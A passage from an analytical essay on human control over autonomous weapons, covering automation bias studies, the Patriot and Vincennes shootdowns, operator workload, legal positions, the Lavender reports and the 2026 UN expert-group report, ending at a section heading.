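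The objection about fire-and-forget weapons is strongest for short flights. A shell is in the air for a minute or so and falls roughly where somebody aimed it. The munition searches for two hours, which leaves far more time for something to go wrong that a person could have seen. The opposite reading, that the duty binds only people who can see what is happening, is awkward because an army could escape the duty by leaving out the video link.

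The ICRC takes a middle position, based on the rule on choosing weapons. A commander may have to use a different weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm by allowing someone to intervene. This seems the most defensible position, since it neither outlaws shells nor rewards an army for choosing not to monitor its attacks. But it assumes that a person who can intervene will usually do so correctly.

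### Two Patriot shootdowns

The ICRC reports that people supervise almost all autonomous weapons now in use and can intervene. One of the best-documented tests of such supervision is the use of the American Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot can engage incoming missiles automatically while its crew watches.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, judged that the criteria for that classification were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still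 in transit, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the air traffic. Their training had focused on generic threats and taught them too little about recognising false alarms.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* reports that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The officer was supervising the weapon but did not know that the order would cause it to fire.

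In January 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

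Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 60,000 encounters without a mistake to rule out a rate that high. A supervisor is most valuable for catching errors this rare, but because mistakes were so rare, the crews had learned that the machine was usually right.

### USS Vincennes

People can also get these decisions wrong. People made the decision to fire on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a fight with Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz. All 290 people on the plane died.

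The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly and recorded that it was climbing. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed and concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

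The displays made the mistake easier to make because the large screens did not show altitude. Crew members had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

The Patriot crew accepted a wrong answer from their system, and the Vincennes crew reported the opposite of what their system correctly showed. Requiring a person to decide would not have prevented either error. Both crews expected an attack, had little time, and lacked an independent source that could have corrected them.

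### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. It can make a supervisor miss a problem the machine has not reported, or follow an instruction that other evidence contradicts.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in 80 students doing a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

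Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could then change their answer after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. Harder tasks and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent affected how often people switched. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more prone to the bias. But the participants were members of the public, and soldiers who use one system every day may behave differently.

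Another 2024 experiment more closely resembled a decision to kill. Colin Holbrook and colleagues had 558 people in two studies classify briefly shown images as enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in one study and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They had already chosen an answer before hearing the robot, so asking operators to decide first does not reliably prevent them from deferring to a machine.

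Professionals do better, though not always by much. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

In two medical studies from 2025, faulty AI advice led trained people into errors. In a trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors already trained in AI diagnosed written cases with a language model's advice. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors scored 73%, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images. In 7% of cases, bad AI advice led them to abandon a correct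 first estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

These numbers vary too widely to apply any one of them to a battlefield. Nobody's life was at stake in the experiments, and most of them presented wrong advice far more often than a good weapon would. The frequent errors may have put participants on their guard, in which case real operators would do worse. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images of luggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. By that logic, an operator will miss a larger share of a munition's mistakes if it is nearly always right.

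But even a biased supervisor can be better than none. When the machine was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were still right 45% of the time.

### Speed

Because of the Earth's curvature, a ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying five metres above the water until it is about 28 km away. The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, or about 30 seconds at 900 metres a second. In that time the crew has to notice it, identify it and fire early enough for the interceptor to reach it. A person can still decide to switch the system to automatic or to hold fire near a civilian air route, but has little time to judge each missile.

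The loitering munition leaves more time to intervene, but less than its two-hour flight suggests. If it is 400 metres up and recognises a vehicle 1,100 metres ahead, it has just under 1,200 metres to fly, which takes about 23 seconds at 50 metres a second. Any delay in the video shortens the time a person has to react. The drone analyst who needed 40 seconds to notice a shepherd would have been too late. Designers can easily fix this by having the munition circle until somebody answers, but this would give a tank time to hide or shoot back.

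### One operator, many munitions

Suppose each munition proposes a target every ten minutes on average, and an operator needs 30 seconds to judge it. One munition keeps the operator busy 5% of the time. With ten munitions, there is a 36% chance that another munition will propose a target while the operator is still judging the first target.

In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported a test in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them to new targets in flight. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly with 16 missiles. The researchers suggested that performance drops sharply once operators are busy about 70% of the time. In the example, operators would reach that level with 14 munitions, or with seven if they spent a minute on each target instead of 30 seconds.

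### When the link fails

Supervision also needs a communications link to the munition, and the risk of jamming is a common reason for building autonomous munitions. Both armies in Ukraine fly some drones on optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot block, but a munition that circles over woods and power lines for two hours cannot easily trail a cable. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) proposes pilot projects for jamming-resistant military links in 2026 and 2027, with validation under real operating conditions only towards 2030.

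The effect of a lost link depends on what the munition does next. The table uses the original mission, in which the munition meets 40 civilian vehicles and has a 1% chance of choosing to attack each. It shows the chance of at least one wrongful engagement if the operator stops a given share of those wrong choices. The 20% and 45% figures come from the radiologists' results and are only illustrative.

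| Wrong choices the operator stops | Link always works | Link is down half the time and the munition attacks anyway | Link is down half the time and the munition holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| 20% | 27% | 30% | 15% |
| 45% | 20% | 27% | 10% |
| 90% | 4% | 20% | 2% |

If the link is unreliable and the munition attacks by itself whenever it loses contact, an excellent operator reduces the risk barely more than a mediocre one. Making the munition hold fire when it loses contact reduces the risk much further, but it also halves the time in which the munition can attack tanks and lets the enemy stop the attack by jamming the link. An army under heavy jamming will be tempted to switch this default off, which would let the munition attack when nobody can see the result.

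### How to make intervention work better

The choice between approval and veto matters when an operator is too busy to respond. The army loses a target if the munition needs approval, but a civilian can die if it attacks unless somebody objects. Approval is therefore better whenever the attack can wait, and assigning fewer munitions to each operator shortens the wait.

Screens can also show the machine's confidence. In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 instructor pilots flew simulated approaches in icy conditions with a decision aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw how its confidence changed from case to case. The pilots who saw these changes stalled significantly less often and were more willing to reverse a response that was not working.

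Showing an operator the system's confidence helps only if that confidence is accurate. The US Air Force's experimental recogniser's confidence scores were far higher than its accuracy, so showing them would have made an operator more likely to accept its mistakes. Puscas adds that dashboards meant to explain an AI system's reasoning bring complications that can weaken a person's control. She also warns that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much. An operator who has seen too many false alarms may reject a correct warning or veto an attack on a real tank. A simple display might show the picture of the target, the nearest civilian objects and the age of the information, with a plain warning when conditions are outside those tested.

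Armies can also measure how often their operators catch mistakes. Airport screening software inserts pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags to keep staff alert and to record what they miss. A munition's control station could similarly show an operator an occasional false target, such as a tractor marked as a tank, and cancel the attack automatically if the operator approved it. By the rule of three, an operator who caught all of 30 planted mistakes would probably miss fewer than 10% of similar ones, which corresponds to the last row of the table. The planted mistakes would have to resemble the recogniser's real ones, and the operator must not be able to tell them from real proposals.

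## Can control before use replace intervention during use?

An operator who catches nine in ten of a munition's mistakes needs a working link, good training and enough time. An army that expects heavy jamming may have none of these. It might argue that it can do without the operator if it has tested the munition well and limited its mission tightly. That argument has four premises:

1. The weapon performs in use as it did in tests.
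2. Limits on place, time and targets keep the situation close to the one the commander judged, right up to the strike.
3. At the moment of attack, no legal or moral duty remains that a person has to carry out.
4. It is fair to hold the people who made the earlier decisions responsible for the result.

A military has to argue separately for each kind of mission that control before use can replace intervention during use, because a premise that is true at sea may be false in a town. Some of the best-known defences of control before use support only the weaker claim that, done well, it partly makes up for poor supervision.

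### Who defends earlier control

The fullest defence of relying on control before use comes from two councils that advise the Dutch government, the AIV (international affairs) and the CAVV (public international law). Their *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) distinguishes a narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target, from a "wider loop", in which people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, plan the attack and consider the consequences for civilians. With a weapon like the Harpy, people are only in the wider loop. The councils say that such a weapon makes no decisions, because it only follows rules that people gave it. People make the final decision to use force when they activate the weapon, rather than when it engages a target. The commander must therefore know how likely the weapon is to misinterpret sensor data and whether its settings could let it attack false targets.

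The Dutch government repeated this reasoning in its 2016 response. In parliament, the GreenLeft party objected that the government should insist on at least a person "on the loop". The government replied that autonomous weapons, used responsibly, are under meaningful human control, and that it rejected only "fully autonomous" weapons that lack such control.

The councils later changed their position. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and says machine-learning systems that select and engage targets "without the possibility of human intervention" cannot comply with existing law. The munition in the 10 km by 10 km box uses machine learning, and nobody can call it off. It could have been acceptable under the councils' 2015 reasoning, but it seems to fall under the ban they proposed in 2021.

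The American standard is more flexible. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Taming Killer Robots* (Cook, 2019) quotes this phrase from the 2012 version, and the 2023 version keeps it. In 2018 the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every context. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control. It therefore allows some weapons that nobody can stop, but a commander can't determine which ones from the text alone.

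In *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Just Security, 2025), Lena Trabucco describes control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators. She thinks the limits a commander sets can matter more than a last-minute intervention. Operators may in some ways have the least control of the three, since they are prone to fatigue, overload and automation bias. But she still calls them essential, because they watch the system in use and can end an attack that is going wrong. She argues for more effort in the earlier stages, but her argument doesn't support removing the operator.

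### Performance outside the test range

There is strong evidence that test results do not reliably carry over to the field. The HX-2 reportedly hit far less often in Ukraine than at Munster, and American self-destructing mines failed far more often in Kuwait than at the proving ground. Trabucco herself accepts that no testing can predict every outcome, especially against an opponent who adapts.

The ICRC's December 2025 position paper treats this as a legal problem. It argues that an attack is indiscriminate if users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects in the circumstances of that attack. Users have to understand the weapon's sensors and target profile, how it can malfunction, and how it reacts to deception. On this view, someone who activates a weapon without knowing what else in the area could trigger it has broken the law, even if the weapon happens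 to hit a tank.

Defenders of control before use can reply that an operator's performance also has to carry over from training to real use. The Patriot crews had trained for generic threats, but in 2003 they faced many friendly aircraft. Nobody has shown that operators who do well in a simulator will do as well after six months of watching a munition that is nearly always right.

This reply weakens the case for relying on operators alone, but an imperfect operator is still a second check. That check helps less if the same conditions mislead both the software and the operator, as when glare hides a tractor's outline from the software and from the person watching the video.

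A better reply is to use the weapon only inside its operating envelope. This works well when the important conditions are few and physical, such as the speed and height of an incoming missile, but less well when the enemy can choose the conditions.

### Between the decision and the strike

Even a weapon that performs as tested can do harm if the situation has changed. Roff and Moyes say that a person must start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. The ICRC sets a stricter standard. Users must satisfy themselves that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must also allow for every change they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits.

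A simple model gives an idea of how tight the time limit must be. Suppose important changes, such as refugees arriving or a crew surrendering, happen at random, on average λ times an hour. The chance of at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). The rates in this table are invented.

| Average time between changes | Within 7 seconds | Within 15 minutes | Within 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
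| 1 hour | 0.2% | 22% | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 1% | 78% | almost 100% |

Most of these changes would not lead to an unlawful strike, because only changes near something the weapon attacks could do so. But as the table shows, a geofence is not enough by itself, because people can still enter the area it confines the weapon to. The limits keep the situation stable only if the mission is short or the place is quiet.

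Planners can also choose targets whose status rarely changes. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would rule out targets such as utility trucks used by soldiers. According to its paper, a weapon that looks for these trucks might attack similar ones full of fleeing civilians, while a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that homes on the signature of an enemy submarine.

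It would permit the munition in the example, which attacks tanks, but the ICRC says only that such targets carry a lower risk.

### What is left for a person to decide

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to cancel an unlawful attack requires that someone be able to cancel it. The ICRC says that people must make the legal assessment before activation, because the weapon acts without them afterwards, but also that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions. These statements are consistent if the advance assessment is the minimum for any launch and monitoring is a further duty wherever feasible. A self-deactivation mechanism, for example, does not satisfy the duty of precaution by itself.

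Roff and Moyes want human legal judgement over each attack at the tactical level, the lowest of the three levels of military command, and say that orders from higher up cannot substitute for it. This rules out a general approving a month of autonomous strikes along a whole front. It is a much weaker objection to a local commander launching one munition into one defined area using that morning's photographs. Roff and Moyes also ask for timely intervention but allow it to come from "another system, process, or human", so an automatic cut-off might satisfy that part of their test.

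Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) divides meaningful human control into three components. People need enough understanding and time to decide, the technology must be reliable and let them intervene, and operational limits must restrict where, when and against what the weapon acts. Human Rights Watch says no component is sufficient alone. On this account, the commander's box and two-hour limit are a form of control but are not enough on their own.

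Cook thinks some of these demands are unrealistic. He criticises a 2014 definition by a committee of robotics researchers and other specialists, which required full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. He argues that nobody who threw a stone or fired a catapult could call it back, so by that definition armies have almost never had meaningful control of their weapons. He is right about the stone, but the thrower had already chosen a target, whereas a searching munition leaves that choice open for two hours. Cook accepts that this is new, and proposes judging control by how long the weapon acts without a person, how large and populated its area is, and how well it discriminates before attacking.

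Better technology would weaken the other objections, but not the objection from human dignity, which applies even to a weapon that never misidentifies anyone. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot comprehend the value of a human life, and that a weapon that represents people by weight, heat or sound dehumanises them. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), hold that only a moral agent may make decisions that affect people's lives, physical integrity and property. The ICRC (2022) cites both ethical and legal grounds for ruling out human targets.

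One reply to the dignity objection is that an artillery shell understands nothing either, and the gunner may never see the people it kills. Supporters of the objection can answer that the gunner, or whoever gave the order, has judged that there are enemies in that place worth attacking now. Someone who launches an anti-personnel autonomous weapon decides only what kind of person should die, and sensor readings determine which individual is killed. This difference is real but a matter of degree, since a gunner who shells a wood because of a rumour has not thought much about the individuals in it.

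Supporters of the dignity objection should also acknowledge that if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same fight, respecting dignity would mean accepting more civilian deaths. There is no good evidence that any such weapon exists, so for now this is a question of principle, but it would become a hard practical question if somebody built one.

It is unclear how far the dignity objection extends, because tanks have people in them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty wording that covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile represents people. A weapon that recognises tanks falls outside this wording, although it kills the crew. Amoroso and Tamburrini's version mentions property, so it seems to cover the tank itself. Yet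 they accept automatic defences under supervision, so even they do not think dignity requires a person to approve every shot.

### Who answers for the result

Suppose the munition destroys a tractor and kills the driver. The developers had too few pictures of tractors, the testers saw no mistakes in 300 encounters, and the commander trusted the staff's estimate of the traffic. Each can say that their part in the death was small. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this an accountability gap, because it may be impossible to prove that any of them had the state of mind that a crime requires. Human Rights Watch adds that punishing someone for the actions of a system beyond their control might be unjust.

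The Dutch councils disagreed in 2015, in a part of their report headed "A shift in accountability instead of an accountability gap". They argued that if the decision to use force moves to the moment of activation, responsibility can move with it. This is convincing in some cases. If the staff had told the commander that the mission had a 33% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and the commander launched it anyway for a minor advantage, the commander would be the obvious person to blame.

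It is less certain whether an international court could convict the commander. Amoroso and Tamburrini include recklessness among the states of mind that can establish criminal responsibility, while Roff and Moyes write that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness during hostilities. The doctrine of command responsibility also fits poorly, because it makes commanders answer for crimes by subordinates under their effective control, and a munition cannot commit a crime. Roff and Moyes would rather treat the weapon as a tool, so that the law applies directly to the person who used it. They also mention Roff's suggestion that the closest comparison is to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train or look after the animal is guilty of dereliction of duty, whatever the animal then does.

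It may also be that nobody did anything wrong, since missions with a 0.2% risk will occasionally kill someone even if everyone involved is careful. This happens with ordinary bombs too, but the driver's family still has a claim to something. In 2021 the Dutch councils suggested that states could accept strict liability, particularly after technical failures, and pay for the damage whether or not anyone was negligent. If states agreed to this, the family would receive compensation, but not an explanation or the name of someone responsible.

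Adding an operator makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. An operator would be in this position if they were blamed for not spotting a tractor in 20 seconds when the developers had left tractors out of the training data. Control before use can make responsibility easier to trace, because a commander can sign a record of the area, the time limit and the estimated risk. Responsibility can therefore be assigned fairly without an operator, but only if armies keep such records and let investigators see them.

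### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single formula for meaningful control. They want human control to prevent unlawful attacks when the machine fails, to make somebody accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent decides. The amount of control needed depends on the mission, so they adapt roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale of human control and attach conditions to its levels.

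| Level | How the attack happens | When they might allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Against targets that people have already identified and mapped, or in structured settings where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present |
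| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | To defend sites or vehicles with people in them |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks within goals that people set beforehand | Never |

States would have to agree on the exceptions at L3 and L4. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming would always be reasons for more human control, because they make a weapon less predictable. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch wider loop too permissive, especially for targets unknown at launch and for places with civilians. They also criticise rules that would treat a missile interceptor like a weapon that searches a city for targets.

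The scale is useful because it ties the degree of control to the circumstances. But the complete ban on L5 is hard to reconcile with their complaint about uniform rules. The ban follows from their first requirement, since nobody can act as a fail-safe for a weapon after losing contact with it, but whether a fail-safe is worth having still depends on what could go wrong.

### A ship, a desert and a town

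The first case is the automatic gun that defends a warship against missiles. The gun is fairly easy to test against a missile's speed and path, and a missile covers the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds. The missile has no crew, so the dignity objection hardly applies, and the captain who ordered automatic mode is plainly responsible for that order. All four premises are nearly true of a single shot. The Dutch councils noted in 2015 that the controllers of the Goalkeeper, a gun of this kind, might have no time to prevent a wrong engagement, though they could shut the system down after one.

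The crew of a missile-defence gun still has to decide when to leave automatic mode. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow such guns at L4, with a person able to veto, and the ICRC lists them among the systems whose users can cancel or suspend an attack. The Patriot shootdowns, which also involved a missile defence, show that someone has to notice when other aircraft enter the area.

Now suppose the munition searches its box for two hours in a desert where a civilian vehicle passes once every ten hours. It meets 0.2 civilian vehicles on average, and with an error rate of 1%, the chance of a wrongful engagement is about 0.2%. In the original box, with 20 civilian vehicles an hour, the risk was still 4% even with an operator who stopped 90% of the wrong choices. Moving the mission to the desert protects civilians far better than adding such an operator.

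Planners can only predict that an area will be empty, though. Herders and smugglers use deserts, and in 1991 American troops drove into their own minefields. Enemy crews may also surrender. If 2% of the tanks that the munition attacks have crews who have just surrendered, those soldiers are in much more danger than civilians are. A video link would let an operator spare some of them.

The positions differ most on this case. On Cook's test, the empty territory counts strongly in the munition's favour and might compensate for the two hours without human control. The American standard could permit the mission after a senior review. The ICRC would accept the target and the place, but would want a person to be able to intervene where feasible and, otherwise, an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to approve each attack. The ICRC's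 answer seems the most reasonable. If jamming makes a link impossible, the remaining risk may be acceptable, but an army that could easily fit a link and chooses not to is endangering surrendering soldiers for very little benefit.

None of the premises holds for an anti-personnel drone in a town. Suppose the drone searches a few streets for people carrying rifles, and its cameras pass over 20 fighters and 2,000 civilians. If it recognises 90% of the fighters and mistakes 1% of the civilians for fighters, perhaps because they are carrying crutches or tools, it identifies 18 fighters and 20 civilians as targets.

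Even perfect recognition of rifles would not be enough to identify who may be attacked. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If they mean to help the enemy, they are taking a direct part in hostilities and soldiers may attack them while they do so, but if they mean to sell the weapons, they remain protected from attack. The two thefts could look identical on camera. People in the street also move, surrender and get hurt within seconds, so limiting use to fifteen minutes would not keep the situation stable.

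Defenders of such drones can point out that frightened soldiers also kill civilians in towns, whereas a drone has no life to protect and so can wait before firing. This is an argument for unmanned weapons, but hardly for leaving people out of the decision, because a drone that can wait can also wait for a person's approval.

### Lavender

Some of the same problems can arise when people formally approve every attack. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak had marked as many as 37,000. About two weeks into the war, they said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them.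 The army then let officers use its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army denied this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each target. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders have seen neither the system nor the records of its use.

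If the officers' figures are right, a 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. That rate is only an estimate from a sample. If the staff had checked 300 people, the true accuracy could plausibly have been from 86% to 93%, which would mean roughly 2,600 to 5,100 mistakes. This range assumes that the system worked the same way throughout, but the officers said that the army sometimes widened its definition of a militant, and that Lavender then marked police and civil defence workers. The original sample would be a poor guide to the accuracy of those later lists. The figures also do not show how many of the people on the lists the army attacked.

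One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Confirming that a target is a man catches a mistake only if the system has marked a woman. If nine in ten of the people wrongly marked were men, the check could catch at most a tenth of the errors.

The officers also described decisions that the army had made far in advance. They said that in the first weeks it allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. A fixed number like this would replace the judgement of proportionality, which depends on the advantage expected from each attack. The officers added that the bombing sometimes came long after an alert that the target had come home, so a strike could kill a family after the target had left.

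Even on the officers' account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because it produced names and people then chose to bomb particular buildings. The ICRC's December 2025 paper excludes such decision-support tools from its scope, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have affected Lavender. Roff and Moyes say that a person who presses a "fire" button without cognitive clarity or awareness, because a computer indicates it, is not exercising control. By that standard, a 20-second check is only nominal control. If the reports are accurate, the army in practice let an earlier sample check replace human judgement about each target, while keeping a person in the loop.

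### Replacement and compensation

A mission can be acceptable without an operator even though control before use does not fully replace one. In the desert example, an operator would save some surrendering crews that the limits on place and time do not protect. A commander who launches without a link to an operator accepts that loss because no link is available.

Partial compensation is easier to establish, and for some risks it is possible to calculate the exchange. If an operator stops a share c of the munition's wrong choices, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement among N civilian vehicles is:

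1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ᴺ

When error rates are small, the risk depends almost entirely on the product of p, 1 − c and N. In the original mission, with p at 1% and 40 vehicles, an operator who stops 90% of the wrong choices reduces the risk from 33% to 4%. An army that loses its link can get the same result by cutting the number of vehicles from 40 to four. At 20 vehicles an hour, that limits the search to 12 minutes. The army could also use a recogniser that makes a tenth as many errors, if it has one and can demonstrate that error rate.

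The exchange works only for vehicles that the munition misidentifies. The formula does not cover a tank whose crew is surrendering, because the munition has identified the tank correctly. A shorter search means fewer attacks on tanks, but each attack may be just as likely to hit a surrendering crew. Reducing the risk in each attack requires a person who can see the crew, or a munition that recognises surrender much more reliably than any in use appears to.

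An operator also cannot fully make up for loose limits on place and time. Suppose an army adds the same excellent operator but lets the munition search for two hours beside a busy road with 120 civilian vehicles an hour. The risk of a wrongful engagement is 21%, compared with 5% for an unsupervised fifteen-minute search of the original box. A rule that required only that somebody be able to intervene would allow the more dangerous mission and forbid the safer one.

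## What have states agreed, and could compliance be checked?

States have agreed that autonomous weapons need control and human judgment, but apparently not that anyone must be able to stop one during an attack. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted the report containing this agreement (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus. EJIL: Talk! dates the adoption to 4 September 2026, although that day's meeting ended after midnight.

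The report sets out elements of an instrument and is not itself a treaty. The group was not asked to decide what kind of instrument it would be, so the elements could end up in a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration. According to a post on the Lieber Institute website, the report does little more than restate existing international humanitarian law (IHL).

### From the draft to the report

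The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising from 2024 onwards. The table compares the December 2025 version, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), with descriptions of the adopted report. These descriptions come mainly from Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and from an automatic transcript of delegates' speeches a week later, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

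| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", to comply with international law | Control and human judgment, direct or indirect, to comply with IHL |
| Types of target, duration, area, number of attacks | States should limit them | Probably still there in some form |
| Attacks on military objects only | States should restrict use to these | Gone by July, with no sign that it returned |
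| A weapon changing its own mission settings | States should prevent significant changes | Missing, according to France |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | The chair removed the paragraph the day before adoption |
| Testing | States should test, including with realistic simulations | Users must be able to understand the weapon's effects, but technical detail on tests is missing |
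| Legal review | States should carry it out | States "must", within their existing duties |
| Review of modified weapons | States should carry it out if the change is significant | Missing, according to France |
| Bias in datasets | States should reduce it "as much as possible" | Probably still there |

The limits on targets, duration and area matter most to a commander. The group's 2023 report already told states to limit all three, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), confirms that these limits were still in the July 2026 draft. Human Rights Watch does not mention them in its later list of cuts, so they probably survived. But Panama complained that the adopted report lacks some measures on how to apply human judgment and control in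 practice, so some of the detail may have been cut.

Even the December draft gave no numbers for its limits on area and duration. A commander who sent 100 munitions to search 10,000 square kilometres for 24 hours would have limited both. The clause would bar an army from launching a weapon with no limits, but a lawyer could not use it to decide whether two hours is too long over a particular road.

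The restriction to military objects was more definite. It would have allowed the munition that attacks only armoured vehicles in the 10 km by 10 km box, and ruled out a drone that looks for propane tanks at petrol stations. The ICRC noticed in August that the restriction had disappeared, and asked states to put it back in a stricter form that would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature.

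The testing clause became stronger and then weaker. The July draft required a weapon's functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for tests in "realistic and variable" environments. On 3 September the chair changed a duty to ensure that people understand the weapon to a duty to ensure that they can understand it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the explanation that understanding is hard to guarantee. In the final negotiations, states removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of these had been in the December draft.

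None of the drafts said how much testing is enough. An army could claim that its users can understand a weapon's effects whether it had tested the weapon on 30 civilian vehicles or 3,000.

### "Must", "should" and "shall"

The chair said the paragraph on making and transferring weapons had to be deleted because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion.

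The wording on legal review, by contrast, became stronger. The December draft listed review among measures that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations, even though parties to Additional Protocol I already have to review their weapons. Stop Killer Robots had asked the group to delete "in addition to their legal obligations". A few hours before adoption, the paragraph on reviews was one of at least six that used "must", according to a statement by Türkiye in a United Nations transcript.

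But Türkiye said that each "must" reflects only existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state already has them. On this reading, a state that had no duty before September to review its weapons still has none. Neither Türkiye nor the United States is a party to the protocol.

The missing clause on modified weapons may matter more in practice. It would have covered, for example, an army that retrains its munition to recognise tanks with tyres on them. The United States told the following week's meeting that the group had run out of time to agree when and how states should review modifications. Machine-learning weapons change often, so a duty to review only the original version would soon fail to cover the software in use.

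The clause on bias in datasets was still in the draft of 3 September, when Armenia welcomed it, and Human Rights Watch does not list it among the cuts. The December draft of the clause covered "unintended" bias but did not say what a dataset should contain. A developer with 10,000 pictures of tanks and 50 of tractors could say they had done what was possible.

### Indirect control

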